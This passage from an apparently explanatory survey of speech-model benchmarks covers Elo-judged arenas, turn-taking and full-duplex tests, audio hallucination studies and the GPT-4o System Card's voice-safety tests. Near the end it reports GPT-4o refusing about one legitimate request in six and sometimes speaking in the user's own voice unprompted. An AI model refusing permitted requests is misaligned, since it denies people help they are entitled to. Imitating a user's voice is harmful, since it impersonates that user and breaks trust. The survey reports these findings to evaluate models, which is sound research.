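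There is no single correct way to sound cheerful, so the benchmark has no reference answers. A judge hears the instruction and the replies of two unnamed models, then picks a winner, with no ties allowed. The results feed into Elo ratings, a system that comes from chess. Each model starts with a rating R of 1,000. After a match between A and B, A's new rating is

$$R'_A = R_A + 32\,(S_A - E_A), \qquad E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

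S_A is 1 if A won and 0 if it lost, and E_A is the expected result based on the old ratings. A model gains 16 points for beating an equally rated model and more for beating a higher-rated one.

People judged only part of the benchmark. Nineteen researchers compared 432 pairs of replies to the 293 instructions the team prepared by hand. For the main ranking of ten models, Gemini 2.5 Pro judged 1,001 pairs on the other 950 instructions, which GPT-4o wrote and speech synthesizers read aloud.

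Qwen2.5-Omni came first with a rating of 1,246 points, ahead of GPT-4o-realtime with 1,239 and ByteDance's Doubao with 1,232. Their win rates run in the opposite order, at 59.0%, 65.7% and 67.9%. Win rates depend on which opponents a model faced, but the ratings are also too close to rank the three models. The 14-point gap between first and third corresponds to an expected win rate of only 52%, and a model earns more than 14 points for a single win against an equally rated opponent.

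The human ranking of six systems differs from Gemini's in the lower places. Listeners ranked LLaMA-Omni last, about 130 points behind SpeechGPT and Mini-Omni, but Gemini's ranking has it more than 230 points ahead of both. The two rankings used different instructions, so the change of judge may not explain the difference. Listeners put a cascade of Whisper, GPT-4o and a speech synthesizer second, behind GPT-4o-realtime. Whisper's transcript omits the user's tone, so the cascade probably won its matches through the content of its answers and the quality of its voice.

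Sentence stress is one aspect of tone that can be tested with right-or-wrong questions. "I didn't take *your* keys" suggests that the speaker took someone else's, while "I didn't take your *keys*" suggests that the speaker took something else. StressTest (Yosha, Maimon and Adi, 2025) tests whether a model can pick the intended meaning from recordings of sentences like these. Leading models of the time did poorly. StressTest covers only listening, whereas S2S-Arena also includes tasks in which the model has to stress the right word itself.

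### How well audio judges agree with people

Jiang and colleagues tested two audio models against the 432 human decisions. They also report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for lucky agreement:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance, about one half when there are two choices.

| Judge | Pairs | Agreement with a person | κ |
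|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 432 | 82.9% | 0.66 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 432 | 73.1% | 0.47 |
| A second person | about 43 | 83.7% | – |

Gemini seems to be about as good as another listener, but the human figure has a margin of error of about 11 points. The six systems also differed widely in quality, so many of the pairs were easy to judge.

Agreement was much weaker in *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (Ayllon, Baird and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from the voice AI company Hume AI. Seven audio models graded the output of speech synthesizers, and the team compared their grades with human listeners' grades. The average correlation for expressive speech was 0.47, and it fell to 0.25 when the team left out tests in which the words or instructions revealed the intended emotion. The models were especially bad at deciding whether a voice still belonged to the same speaker when it was, for example, furious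 or very slow. They are useful for checking speech against a stated target, such as a number that the system had to read out, but much less useful when the judgment depends entirely on listening closely. The comparison covers only synthesizers, so agreement on conversational replies could differ.

A judge that relies on the words can also fail to notice when a system promises to whisper and then speaks normally. *InteractionBench* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2026) therefore detects whispering from the sound itself, by measuring how much of the reply has the regular vibration of a normal voice. Of the seven live voice systems tested, Gemini 3.1 Flash Live whispered on request in 8 of 10 trials, and no other system did so in more than two. When the user whispered a request, such as asking for a reminder while a baby slept, only 2 of 35 replies were quieter than usual. The acoustic rule wrongly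 classified as a whisper one reply in a normal voice that consisted mostly of "s"-like sounds, and the team corrected the result by hand.

The order of two clips may also influence a judge, which is presumably why Park and colleagues showed their judge every pair in both orders. A judge might favor models from its own company too. This could be a problem for He and colleagues, who use a Gemini model to grade systems that include Gemini Live, though only for decisions about meaning. Nobody has shown that this changed their results.

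### How current models sound

*SPEARBench* (Thebaud, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares models' answers with those people gave in the same conversations. It uses 5,419 exchanges, selected from recorded conversations, in which one speaker asks a question and the other answers. Each model hears the conversation up to the end of the question and gives its own answer. The same software then measures the model's answer and the person's. The table shows three of the seven models.

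| | People | Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | GPT-Realtime-2 | Qwen3-Omni |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted MOS | 2.22 | 4.11 | 4.27 | 4.34 |
| Correlation between the arousal of question and answer | 0.53 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Variation in pitch | 0.321 | 0.299 | 0.164 | 0.219 |
| Turn-taking score | 4.99 | 5.35 | 5.33 | 5.34 |
| Answers that overlap the question | 33.8% | 0% | 23.6% | 0% |
| Average delay of the other answers | 742 ms | 1,154 ms | 2,182 ms | 2,724 ms |

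Arousal is how excited or calm a voice sounds. When a questioner sounds excited, people tend to sound excited when they answer, but the models hardly do. Most of the models also speak with a much flatter pitch than people do.

Some of the automatic scores are lower for people than for the models. The human answers probably lose points on predicted MOS because they are recordings of ordinary conversation instead of clean synthetic speech. The turn-taking score comes from a network that predicts who will speak next, and it is higher when the timing is easier to predict. Five of the seven models scored higher than the human answers, even though people overlapped a third of the questions, so a higher score doesn't mean more humanlike timing.

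Ayllon and colleagues collected 48,053 human ratings of 15 live voice systems across 50 scenarios. In some, the user says yes to an important step but sounds hesitant or afraid, and the system should notice. Gemini 3.1 Flash Live scored 3.76 out of 5 on these scenarios and GPT-Realtime-2 scored 3.74. A cascade built from Deepgram's speech software and GPT-4o mini was rated the most natural-sounding with difficult callers and bad phone lines, at 4.27, compared with 4.19 for Gemini.

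Each system also received the same scenarios as audio or as a transcript. With nine naturalistic scenarios, audio raised the scores of four systems and lowered those of ten. With ten scripted scenarios, it raised the scores of ten systems and lowered those of five. The effect reversed between the two sets for nine systems, so most of these differences are weak evidence about a system in general. GPT-Realtime-2 is an exception because it scored 0.17 points higher with audio in both sets.

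### Pauses, backchannels and turns

Latency is the time between the end of the user's speech and the start of the reply. In smooth English conversation, people usually pause for 200 to 250 milliseconds between turns, so short a time that they must anticipate the end of the other person's turn. While listening, they give backchannels, short signals such as "mm-hmm" that show attention without taking over. A barge-in is an interruption by the user while the system is talking. A full-duplex system can listen and speak at the same time, while a half-duplex system has to alternate.

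*Full-Duplex-Bench* (Lin, Lian and colleagues, 2025) tests four situations. It plays a recording of a user to the system in real time, records the system's output, and uses a speech recognizer to mark the time of each word.

| Situation | Recordings | Good behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| The user pauses mid-turn | 216 real, 137 synthetic | Stay silent |
| The user talks at length | 55 real | Give well-timed backchannels without taking over |
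| The user finishes | 119 real | Reply promptly |
| The user interrupts | 200 synthetic | Reply promptly to the new request |

The main measure is the takeover rate. A system's speech counts as a backchannel if it lasts less than a second and has fewer than two words, and any other speech is a takeover. With TO_i equal to 1 if the system takes over in recording i and 0 if it doesn't,

$$\mathrm{TOR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathrm{TO}_i$$

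The ideal takeover rate is 0 for the first two situations and 1 for the others. Latency is averaged over takeovers only. After an interruption, GPT-4o also grades the reply from 0 to 5.

To judge the timing of backchannels, Lin and colleagues use an earlier experiment in which an average of 59 people heard each recording and said "hmm" or "yes" wherever it felt appropriate. They divide the recording into windows of 200 milliseconds. If P(i) is the share of the system's backchannels in window i and Q(i) is the listeners' share, the mismatch is the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

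$$\mathrm{JSD} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i P(i)\log_2\frac{P(i)}{M(i)} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_i Q(i)\log_2\frac{Q(i)}{M(i)}, \qquad M(i) = \frac{P(i)+Q(i)}{2}$$

The divergence is 0 when the timing is identical and 1 when there is no overlap. If half of the listeners' backchannels fall in one window and half in another, a system that gives a single backchannel in the first window gets a divergence of 0.31, even though it responded at a good moment. Since the responses of 59 people spread over many windows, even an attentive human listener would score well above 0. The best system scored 0.896, which is hard to interpret without a score for a single human listener.

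| System | Takeovers in real pauses | Takeovers while the user talks at length | Takeovers when the user finishes | Latency when the user finishes | Grade after an interruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dGSLM | 93.5% | 69.1% | 97.5% | 0.352 s | 0.20 |
| Moshi | 98.0% | 100% | 94.1% | 0.265 s | 0.77 |
| Freeze-Omni | 48.1% | 63.6% | 33.6% | 0.953 s | 3.62 |
| Gemini Live, 2.0 | 31.0% | 9.1% | 65.5% | 1.301 s | 3.38 |

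dGSLM is a pure speech model trained on telephone calls. Like Moshi, it replies almost as fast as a person and takes nearly every turn on offer, but it also takes nearly every turn that is not on offer. A system that never stopped talking would look excellent if testers measured only what happens when the user finishes. *FLEXI* (2025), another benchmark, attributes Moshi's short delays largely to its habit of starting before the user has finished.

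Caution about taking turns also has drawbacks. *CounselPlex* (2026) presents a counselling model that took over in only 21.3% of the real pauses and still answered 99.2% of finished turns, but its average latency was 0.988 seconds and it gave no detectable backchannels. With added backchannel cues, it gave some but also took over more often in the pauses.

InteractionBench runs similar tests on newer systems. These are the percentages of trials passed.

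| System | Gives backchannels | Waits through a pause | Answers on time | Keeps going after the user's "mhm" | Handles an interruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Live | 60 | 77 | 97 | 97 | 93 |
| GPT-Realtime-2.1 | 10 | 87 | 93 | 50 | 90 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | 50 | 46 | 96 | 83 | 100 |
| PersonaPlex | 83 | 75 | 18 | 77 | 93 |
| Moshi | 78 | 29 | 4 | 70 | 36 |
| Cascade | 5 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 23 |

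Each figure comes from 30 trials or fewer, so the margin of error can reach about 20 points. The cascade's results follow from its design. It treats half a second of silence as the end of a turn, so it speaks in every 1.5-second pause, and an "mhm" can't disrupt its speech because it doesn't process incoming audio while speaking.

Moshi has the second-best backchannel score on InteractionBench but the worst possible takeover rate in Full-Duplex-Bench's backchannel test. The two benchmarks use different recordings and different rules. Full-Duplex-Bench counts a two-word "oh, really" as a takeover, while InteractionBench allows speech of up to three seconds or ten words, provided the system also gives at least one short acknowledgment. *TurnBench* (2026) criticizes full-duplex benchmarks in general for making up their own definitions of backchannels and interruptions instead of taking them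 from linguistics.

### Speech that is not meant for the system

A system should stop speaking when its user interrupts, but not every time it hears a voice. *Full-Duplex-Bench v1.5* (Lin, Kuan and colleagues, 2025) tests this by adding a voice while the system is speaking. GPT-4o then classifies the system's reaction from a transcript. The table gives the percentage of trials in which the system behaved as desired.

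| What happens | Desired behaviour | GPT-4o Realtime | Gemini Live, 2.0 | Nova Sonic | Freeze-Omni | Moshi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user interrupts | Respond | 78 | 33 | 24 | 72 | 50 |
| The user says "uh-huh" | Resume | 70 | 93 | 98 | 80 | 6 |
| The user talks to someone else | Resume | 2 | 99 | 90 | 25 | 19 |
| A stranger talks in the background | Resume | 4 | 30 | 98 | 25 | 7 |

GPT-4o Realtime stopped within about 0.2 seconds in all four situations. This made it the best at handling interruptions but nearly unusable when other people were talking nearby. Amazon's Nova Sonic ignored other speakers but usually talked over its own user, so a test of interruptions alone would have ranked it last. These systems date from 2024 and 2025, but the trade-off is still a good reason to report results for all four situations.

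In *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether voice systems can carry out tasks for their users. They recorded 12 people making 100 requests, with natural hesitations and changes of mind, such as asking for a flight to New York and then switching to Boston. A system passes a task if it calls the right software functions with the right details. GPT-Realtime passed 60% of the tasks and a cascade with GPT-4o passed 45%. When users corrected themselves, GPT-Realtime passed 59% and the cascade passed 18%. Gemini Live 3.1 was the fastest system, taking an average of 4.25 seconds to deliver the answer, but it didn't respond to 22 of the 100 requests.

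### Where the clock starts and stops

Measured latency depends heavily on the set-up. Two studies that ran GLM-4-Voice on different graphics cards reported latencies of 3.244 and 1.563 seconds. For Moshi, in the test where the user finishes a turn, the *Full-Duplex-Bench* paper reports 0.265 seconds, but the project page gives 0.112 seconds.

The measured delay also depends on where the measurement ends. *HiThink Turn* (2026), which describes a module that decides when a system should speak, reports a delay of 0.160 seconds for the module and 0.625 seconds for the whole system. In the third version of Full-Duplex-Bench, the voice model Ultravox began to speak after 3.88 seconds but took 8.40 seconds to give the answer. It filled the gap with phrases such as "Let me check on that" in 88% of its responses, often while the user was still talking.

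Network delay can improve a system's score. GPT-Live is the only system in InteractionBench whose server reports its own clock, so He and colleagues could score it both by that clock and by when the audio reached the listener, about 1.5 seconds later. GPT-Live waited through 23 of 30 pauses as timed at the listener's end, but it spoke in 28 of them by the server's clock. Each pause lasted 1.5 seconds, so the delay pushed most of this speech past the end of the pause, where the test didn't count it as a fault. Without the delay, GPT-Live's overall timing score drops from 86% to 56%. The other commercial systems may have benefited in the same way, and a faster connection could make any of them interrupt more.

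Human timing also varies too much for the usual figure of about 200 milliseconds to be a fixed target. In SPEARBench, people took an average of 742 milliseconds to answer a question, excluding answers that overlapped it. According to He and colleagues, TurnBench finds that the next speaker typically starts 151 milliseconds before the previous one has finished. GPT-Live started 100 to 500 milliseconds early in 21 of 30 trials, by the server's clock. InteractionBench fails any answer that starts more than 50 milliseconds early, so it would also fail many human answers.

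### Why a fixed recording is not enough

The first Full-Duplex-Bench plays the user's interruption about seven seconds after the first request, whatever the system is doing. By then, a system that gives a short answer has finished and a very slow one may not have started, so there may be no reply to interrupt. InteractionBench tries to time the interruption from the start of the reply, but the interruptions came 0.4 to 0.8 seconds into the replies of some systems and 1.6 to 2.9 seconds into those of others.

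*DuplexAct* (Dong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) uses fixed recordings only for behaviours where the system's own speech doesn't affect the test, which are waiting, ignoring irrelevant speech, taking a turn and giving backchannels. For stopping, holding the floor, recovering from an interruption and interrupting the user, a text model tracks the system's words and times the user's next line to fit them. That line is prerecorded, so every system receives the same words. *DuplexAct* also checks what the system does afterwards. For example, a system that stops for an interruption has to stay silent until the user has finished.

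A prerecorded user can't react to what the system says, either. In InteractionBench's long conversations, 17 of the 52 test questions assume that the assistant did or didn't say something earlier. Five times, a system's replies made the expected answer wrong, and He and colleagues had to leave the question out of that system's score.

The second version of Full-Duplex-Bench replaces the recording with GPT-Realtime, which plays the user live and works through a series of goals. This lets the conversation develop, but *Instruct-FD* (2026) objects that it makes results harder to reproduce and limits the test to what GPT-Realtime can do. *τ-Voice* (2026) adds that testers can't set exactly when the interruptions happen.

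*Talking Turns* (Arora, Lu and colleagues, 2025) avoids the limits of a simulated user by having people talk to Moshi and to a cascade that waits for silence before it replies. Asking people to rate every turn would have been too expensive, so the team trained a judge model on Switchboard, a collection of telephone calls, and compared the systems' timing with the judge's predictions. The systems interrupted at the wrong moments and rarely gave backchannels. The cascade took over in 37.1% of the users' pauses, while the cascade in InteractionBench took over in all of them, probably because many natural pauses are shorter than 1.5 seconds. Lin, Lian and colleagues point out that such a study is hard to repeat with other participants, and that a judge trained on one set of conversations may not suit others.

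## Reporting sounds that are not there: hallucination tests

A model hallucinates when it presents something as fact without support from the evidence. *MISHAP-Bench* (Soi, Segalini and colleagues, 2026) separates two ways an audio model can do this. One is to make a false claim about the world, such as that a song won an award it never won, which text models also do. The other is to make a false claim about the recording, such as that there are two meows in a clip that contains only background noise. Text models can't make this second kind of mistake, so audio researchers have had to build their own tests for it.

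### Asking about absent sounds

Kuan, Huang and Lee (2024), in *Understanding Sounds, Missing the Questions*, used yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a sound of a dog in the audio?" Half of the questions named a sound that was in the clip. The other half named an absent sound, which they picked at random, from sounds common in the collection ("popular"), or from sounds that often accompany those in the clip ("adversarial"). For a recording of traffic, a random choice might be a sheep and an adversarial one a car horn. Plausible sounds are harder to reject because a model can guess them from the scene.

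In *Can Large Audio-Language Models Truly Hear?*, Kuan and Lee (2024) added questions about the order of sounds and about who or what made them. They paired the recordings and asked the same question about both recordings in each pair.

| Task | Questions | Example | Answer is "yes" | Answer is "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presence | 10,800 | Is there a dog barking? | A dog, a cat and a cough | The same mix without the dog |
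| Order | 3,116 | Does the dog bark before the horn honks? | Dog, then horn | Horn, then dog |
| Source | 1,614 | Is there an infant crying? | An infant cries and a woman laughs | A woman cries and an infant laughs |

The clips for the presence task are short sound effects mixed into everyday background recordings, so one sound can be removed without changing anything else. The wording of some MMAU questions gives away the answer, but that can't happen here because the right answer differs between the recording with the sound and the one without it.

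### Scoring a model that mostly says yes

Suppose that a model answers 200 presence questions, half of them about absent sounds, and says "yes" to 180.

| | Model says "no" | Model says "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Sound absent | 15 | 85 |
| Sound present | 5 | 95 |

Its accuracy is (15 + 95) / 200 = 55%, which gives no hint that it reported 85 of the 100 absent sounds. If 180 of the 200 questions had been about sounds that were present, the same habits would have earned it 87%. Both studies therefore treat "no" as the answer to be detected:

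$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{correct "no"}}{\text{all "no"}} = \frac{15}{20} = 75\%, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{correct "no"}}{\text{all absent sounds}} = \frac{15}{100} = 15\%$$

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2 \times 0.75 \times 0.15}{0.75 + 0.15} = 25\%$$

The low recall reveals the problem. But F1 has its own weakness, as the scores of models that ignore the audio show.

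| Strategy | Accuracy | Recall | F1 | Both questions in a pair right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always "no" | 50 | 100 | 66.7 | 0 |
| Toss a coin | 50 | 50 | 50 | 25 |

A model can get a respectable F1 by answering "no" to every question. The pair score penalizes models that always answer "no" or always answer "yes", because a model has to change its answer when the recording changes.

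### What the 2024 models did

Kuan and Lee tested seven open models and two from Google. Their cascade described each recording in a sentence using EnCLAP, a specialist captioning model, then answered from that description using Llama-3.1-8B. These are some of the results for presence. GAMA is an open model for general audio.

| Model | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 | Share of "yes" | Both in a pair right |
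|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 54.4 | 93.3 | 11.5 | 20.5 | 92.2 | 3.8 |
| SALMONN-13B | 59.5 | 84.0 | 23.5 | 36.7 | 86.0 | 7.3 |
| GAMA | 62.2 | 68.9 | 44.7 | 54.2 | 67.5 | 10.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 46.0 | 51.6 | 96.6 | 67.2 | 4.0 | 2.2 |
| Cascade | 59.2 | 56.4 | 97.6 | 71.5 | 12.5 | 16.3 |

Qwen2-Audio answered "yes" to almost every question, while Gemini 1.5 Pro almost never did. Gemini's F1 was more than three times Qwen2-Audio's, but its pair score was even lower. The cascade had the best F1 and the best pair score, but random guessing would have scored higher on pairs. Its captions probably left out many of the added sounds, so the text model answered "no".

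The cascade did not lead on every test. It again had the highest F1 on the order test, 65.0%, but always answering "no" would score 66.7%. On the source test it scored below Gemini 1.5 Pro, whose 63.1% was also lower than the score for always answering "no".

The earlier study by Kuan and colleagues gives stronger evidence for cascades. They tested four audio models and two cascades on presence questions, and both cascades had a higher F1 than every audio model, however the absent sounds were chosen. With random absent sounds, the cascade that used ChatGPT was also the most accurate, at 79.8% against 67.6% for the best audio model. Qwen-Audio-Chat's F1 fell from 46.4% with random sounds to 28.4% with popular ones and 20.8% with adversarial ones.

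### Describing first, answering second

To investigate why models report sounds that are not there, Kuan and colleagues had the same models describe the clips and checked the nouns in each description against reference captions and labels. Of the things that Qwen-Audio-Chat mentioned, 27.8% were not in the references, almost the same as the 27.4% for a specialist captioning model. The researchers concluded that such models can process the sound but have trouble understanding a direct question about it. Telling SALMONN-7B to consider the question carefully raised its F1 by 28.4 points, whereas telling it to "Listen" added only 5.3.

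This argument has a gap, because a model can match the specialist and still miss most of what is in a clip. Qwen-Audio-Chat's descriptions covered only 15.1% of the items in the references, and the specialist's covered 15.0%.

Kuan and Lee based a remedy, which they call MATCH, on this diagnosis. The tester first tells the model to describe the audio, then asks the question with the description still in the conversation. If the description mentions car horns, voices and a traffic signal, the model can check it before answering whether there was thunder. Each cell below gives the score for the direct question, then the score when the model describes the audio first.

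| Model and task | F1 | Accuracy | Both in a pair right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio, presence | 20.5 / 63.8 | 54.4 / 67.1 | 3.8 / 25.2 |
| Qwen2-Audio, order | 1.1 / 37.9 | 50.0 / 52.7 | 0.4 / 18.6 |
| Qwen2-Audio, source | 6.5 / 47.0 | 49.2 / 51.6 | 2.7 / 17.5 |
| SALMONN-13B, presence | 36.7 / 70.5 | 59.5 / 65.1 | 7.3 / 22.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, presence | 58.9 / 66.7 | 54.1 / 45.3 | 10.2 / 2.2 |

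Describing the audio first clearly helped the two open models on questions about whether a sound was present. On questions about order and source, Qwen2-Audio's accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of its large F1 gain came from answering "no" more often. Gemini 1.5 Flash got worse by every measure except F1.

The tendency to answer "yes" may also come from training, since a model that has learned only to describe sounds that are present has little basis for answering "no". Kuan and Lee (2025), in *Teaching Audio-Aware Large Language Models What Does Not Hear*, trained one model on descriptions of what was in each clip and another on an equal number of examples, half of which listed sounds that were absent. The second model was more accurate on presence questions (77.5%, compared with 66.3% for the first) and answered "yes" less often (63.4%, compared with 74.8%).

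A third group changed how the model picks its words. Hsu, Chiang and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing Object Hallucination in Large Audio-Language Models via Audio-Aware Decoding*, ran each question twice, once with the recording and once with silence of the same length. If s is the score that the model gives a possible next token before converting scores to probabilities, they replaced it with

$$s' = (1+\alpha)\,s_{\text{recording}} - \alpha\,s_{\text{silence}}$$

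This favours words that become more likely when the model hears the recording. With α = 1 and random absent sounds, Qwen2-Audio's share of "yes" fell from 82.6% to 59.6% and its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 76.2%. With adversarial sounds, F1 rose from 28.1% to 43.5% but accuracy fell from 46.9% to 46.0%. Removing the bias doesn't help a model that can't tell a plausible sound from one that is in the recording, so misunderstanding the question can't be the whole problem.

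### Questions that take the sound for granted

Newer models are better at answering when asked directly whether a sound is present. *Audio Hallucination Attacks* (Seth, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a clip of ocean waves without seagulls. Gemini 3 Pro gave the correct answer when asked whether seagulls were audible, but described them when asked how far away they seemed to be. The table shows how often models' responses treated an absent sound as present, as judged by another text model.

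| Model | Random sound, asked directly | Random sound, presupposed | Plausible sound, asked directly | Plausible sound, presupposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10.9 | 59.7 | 22.0 | 71.1 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 22.6 | 76.3 | 21.4 | 86.0 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 1.9 | 87.1 | 15.6 | 89.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 23.6 | 68.7 | 28.3 | 79.2 |

A test with only direct questions would have made Audio Flamingo 3 seem almost free of hallucinations. But these rates count only absent sounds, so a model that denied hearing anything would score perfectly.

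Reasoning before answering doesn't reliably reduce hallucinations. When Seth and colleagues told Qwen2.5-Omni to think step by step, its error rate for random sounds fell from 23.6% to 13.6% on direct questions but rose from 68.7% to 82.9% on questions that presupposed the sound. Having a model describe the clip first can also lead to errors. In one test, a synthetic voice wondered aloud about a car horn before a piece of music played. Gemini 3 Pro's description of the clip included a "horn" that wasn't there, and the model gave a start and end time when asked when the horn sounded.

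Soi and colleagues used an audio model to help write 12,000 misleading open-ended questions, half about the recording and half about the world. A text model judged whether the evidence supported each reply. For questions about the world, it could search the web. Gemini 3.7 Flash hallucinated in 36.5% of its replies and Qwen2.5-Omni in 36.1%, the two lowest rates among ten models.

| Subject of the question | Gemini 3.7 Flash | Qwen2.5-Omni |
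|---|---|---|
| Music: the recording | 73.6 | 56.8 |
| Music: the world | 35.2 | 38.5 |
| Environmental sound: the recording | 62.6 | 50.6 |
| Environmental sound: the world | 18.3 | 15.2 |
| Speech: the recording | 9.5 | 37.2 |
| Speech: the world | 19.9 | 18.1 |

Gemini is good at rejecting false claims about what someone said, presumably because it can check them against the words, but poor at rejecting false claims about music. Neither overall figure estimates how often the models hallucinate in ordinary use, because every question was designed to mislead them. The judge also relied on written descriptions of the clips, so it could count a real sound as invented if the description left it out.

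Qwen2.5-Omni had a low hallucination rate partly because it declined to answer about three-quarters of the questions about the world for speech and environmental sound. Its successor, Qwen3-Omni, hallucinated in 63.6% of its replies overall.

Open-ended scoring can distinguish replies that admit uncertainty from invented answers, which older right-or-wrong scoring often can't do. Soi and colleagues had people re-mark 1,000 replies from each of two earlier benchmarks. The original scoring rules gave much higher hallucination rates than the human markers did, because those rules penalized replies that admitted uncertainty or corrected a misleading question.

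### Words invented from silence and noise

One of those two benchmarks, *HalluAudio*, has 5,720 questions. For its speech part, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) played models clips without intelligible speech and asked, "What does the speaker say in the recording?" Ten of eleven models scored below 10%. For one such clip, MiMo-Audio output "Thank you for watching!" and GPT-4o-Audio began a passage about the rising cost of higher education.

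The eleventh model, LLaMA-Omni2, scored 99.9%, but it replied to the same clip that it had no access to the recording. A model that always gave this reply would get a perfect score on this test without processing any audio. Gemini 2.5 Flash, by contrast, invented a sentence for the noise clip, yet often refused to answer questions about recordings when it could have answered them.

The wording of the question may matter as much for speech as for other sounds, since asking what "the speaker" says implies that there is one. In *MECAT* (2025), a benchmark for describing audio in detail, models had to caption the speech in two clips that contained none. Qwen2.5-Omni 7B invented words for both, while Qwen3-Omni-Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash reported no speech. Two clips are weak evidence, but the result fits the pattern of newer models doing better when the request doesn't mislead them.

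Models can also invent words when someone is speaking. *Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps* (2026) counts a transcript as hallucinated based on both its word errors and how much its meaning differs from the original. By this measure, Qwen2-Audio and Voxtral-3B rarely hallucinated on parliamentary speeches but did so in up to 20% of cases on noisy telephone calls.

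Cascades have the same weakness if their speech recognizer does. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026) found that Whisper large-v3 output words for 61.9% of 42 silent clips, 97.0% of 600 music clips and 89.9% of 1,168 clips of other sounds without speech. This also affects generative measures that rely on Whisper, because a speech model that outputs silence or noise could get credit for a sentence that Whisper hallucinated.

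Other published rates for Whisper large-v3 on audio without speech vary widely. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites 40.3% from an earlier study. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) reports 86.9%. The rate depends on the choice of clips and the definition of an error. For Zolkepli's silent clips, it rises from 61.9% to 100% if a lone full stop counts as an error.

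A recognizer can avoid inventing words by writing less, just as a model can avoid reporting absent sounds by always answering "no". One version of Whisper with extra training on Malay speech and non-speech audio wrote words for 16.7% of the silent clips, but it recovered only 41.1% of phrases that were actually spoken, compared with 69.8% for the original. Zolkepli therefore trained Whisper on both non-speech clips and clips of a synthetic voice speaking the phrases Whisper tends to invent. The best resulting model wrote words for 2.4% of the silent clips and recovered 82.7% of the spoken phrases, though it still wrote words for 47.8% of real recordings without a voice.

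## Bias, harmful speech and voice imitation: the GPT-4o voice tests and after

A model that recognizes speech correctly can still do harm, for example by serving people with some accents worse than others, saying something abusive, or copying the voice of the person talking to it. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes how the company tested its commercial voice model for such risks before release.

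OpenAI began with red teaming, in which people try to make a system misbehave. More than 100 outside testers, who together spoke 45 languages, tested successive versions of GPT-4o from March to June 2024. OpenAI turned some of the problems they found into quantitative tests. It also took existing written tests, had its speech synthesizer Voice Engine read them aloud, and scored the words of the model's replies. It scored the sound only where it had to, as with voice cloning.

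| Risk | Test | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Different treatment of different voices | The same kinds of task in 3 of OpenAI's own voices and in 27 varied ones | Marginally lower scores with the varied voices, not statistically significant; no difference in refusals |
| Harmful content | Written safety tests, read aloud | 93% of replies not unsafe, against 95% in writing |
| Imitating a voice | A classifier compares the output with the approved voice | Caught all meaningful deviations |
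| Identifying a speaker | Requests the model should refuse, and requests it should answer | 98% and 83% handled correctly |
| Guessing traits from a voice | Requests to refuse, and requests to answer cautiously | 84% handled correctly |

### Naming speakers and guessing traits

The speaker test includes both requests GPT-4o should refuse and requests it should answer, because a model could pass a test of refusals alone by refusing everything. If a celebrity says an ordinary sentence, GPT-4o should refuse to identify the speaker. If an unknown person recites "four score and seven years ago", it should name Abraham Lincoln as the source of the words. An early version of the model refused 83% of the requests it should have refused and answered 70% of those it should have answered. The released version reached 98% and 83%, so it still turned down about one legitimate request in six.

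These figures measure whether the model follows a policy, but not whether it is capable of recognizing the celebrity, which matters for surveillance.

OpenAI distinguishes traits that a voice might plausibly reveal, such as accent or nationality, from traits it can't, such as intelligence, religion or a criminal record. GPT-4o should hedge its answers about the plausible traits, for example by saying that someone sounds British "based on the audio", and refuse to guess the others. Accuracy rose from 60% in the early version to 84% in the released one. Because this score combines both kinds of request, the remaining 16% could be needless refusals to name an accent or guesses about someone's intelligence.

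### Catching a copied voice

During testing, GPT-4o occasionally began to speak in the user's own voice without being asked. OpenAI responded by training the model on a few preset voices made with actors, and by adding a separate classifier that checks the output and cuts it off if the voice is wrong. The reported result is for the classifier. OpenAI doesn't report how often the model copies a voice, except to say that it is rare.

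The classifier had a recall of 1.0, meaning that it missed nothing in the test, and a precision of 0.96 in English, meaning that 4% of its alarms were false. In other languages the precision was 0.95. Precision depends on how common the problem is, so it doesn't carry over from a test to ordinary use. If r is the recall, f is the share of normal speech that sets off a false alarm, and π is the share of cases in which the voice really is wrong, then

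$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\,\pi}{r\,\pi + f\,(1-\pi)}$$

If half of the test cases were copied voices, a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.96 would imply a false-positive rate f of about 4.2%. If only one conversation in a thousand contained a copied voice, the same classifier would raise about 42 false alarms for each real one, and its precision would be a little over 2%. The real numbers may be much better, since this mix of cases is invented, but OpenAI acknowledges that its safeguard disconnects more non-English conversations than necessary. Perfect recall still justifies considerable inconvenience if the alternative is a voice assistant that impersonates its users.

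### The same words in different voices

To test whether GPT-4o treated speakers unequally, OpenAI used Voice Engine to read tasks aloud in the company's own three voices and in 27 English voices of men and women from many countries. The tasks were trivia questions (TriviaQA), exam questions (part of MMLU) and two tests of common sense and text continuation (HellaSwag and Lambada). A second set of conversations tested whether the model refused the same requests regardless of who made them.

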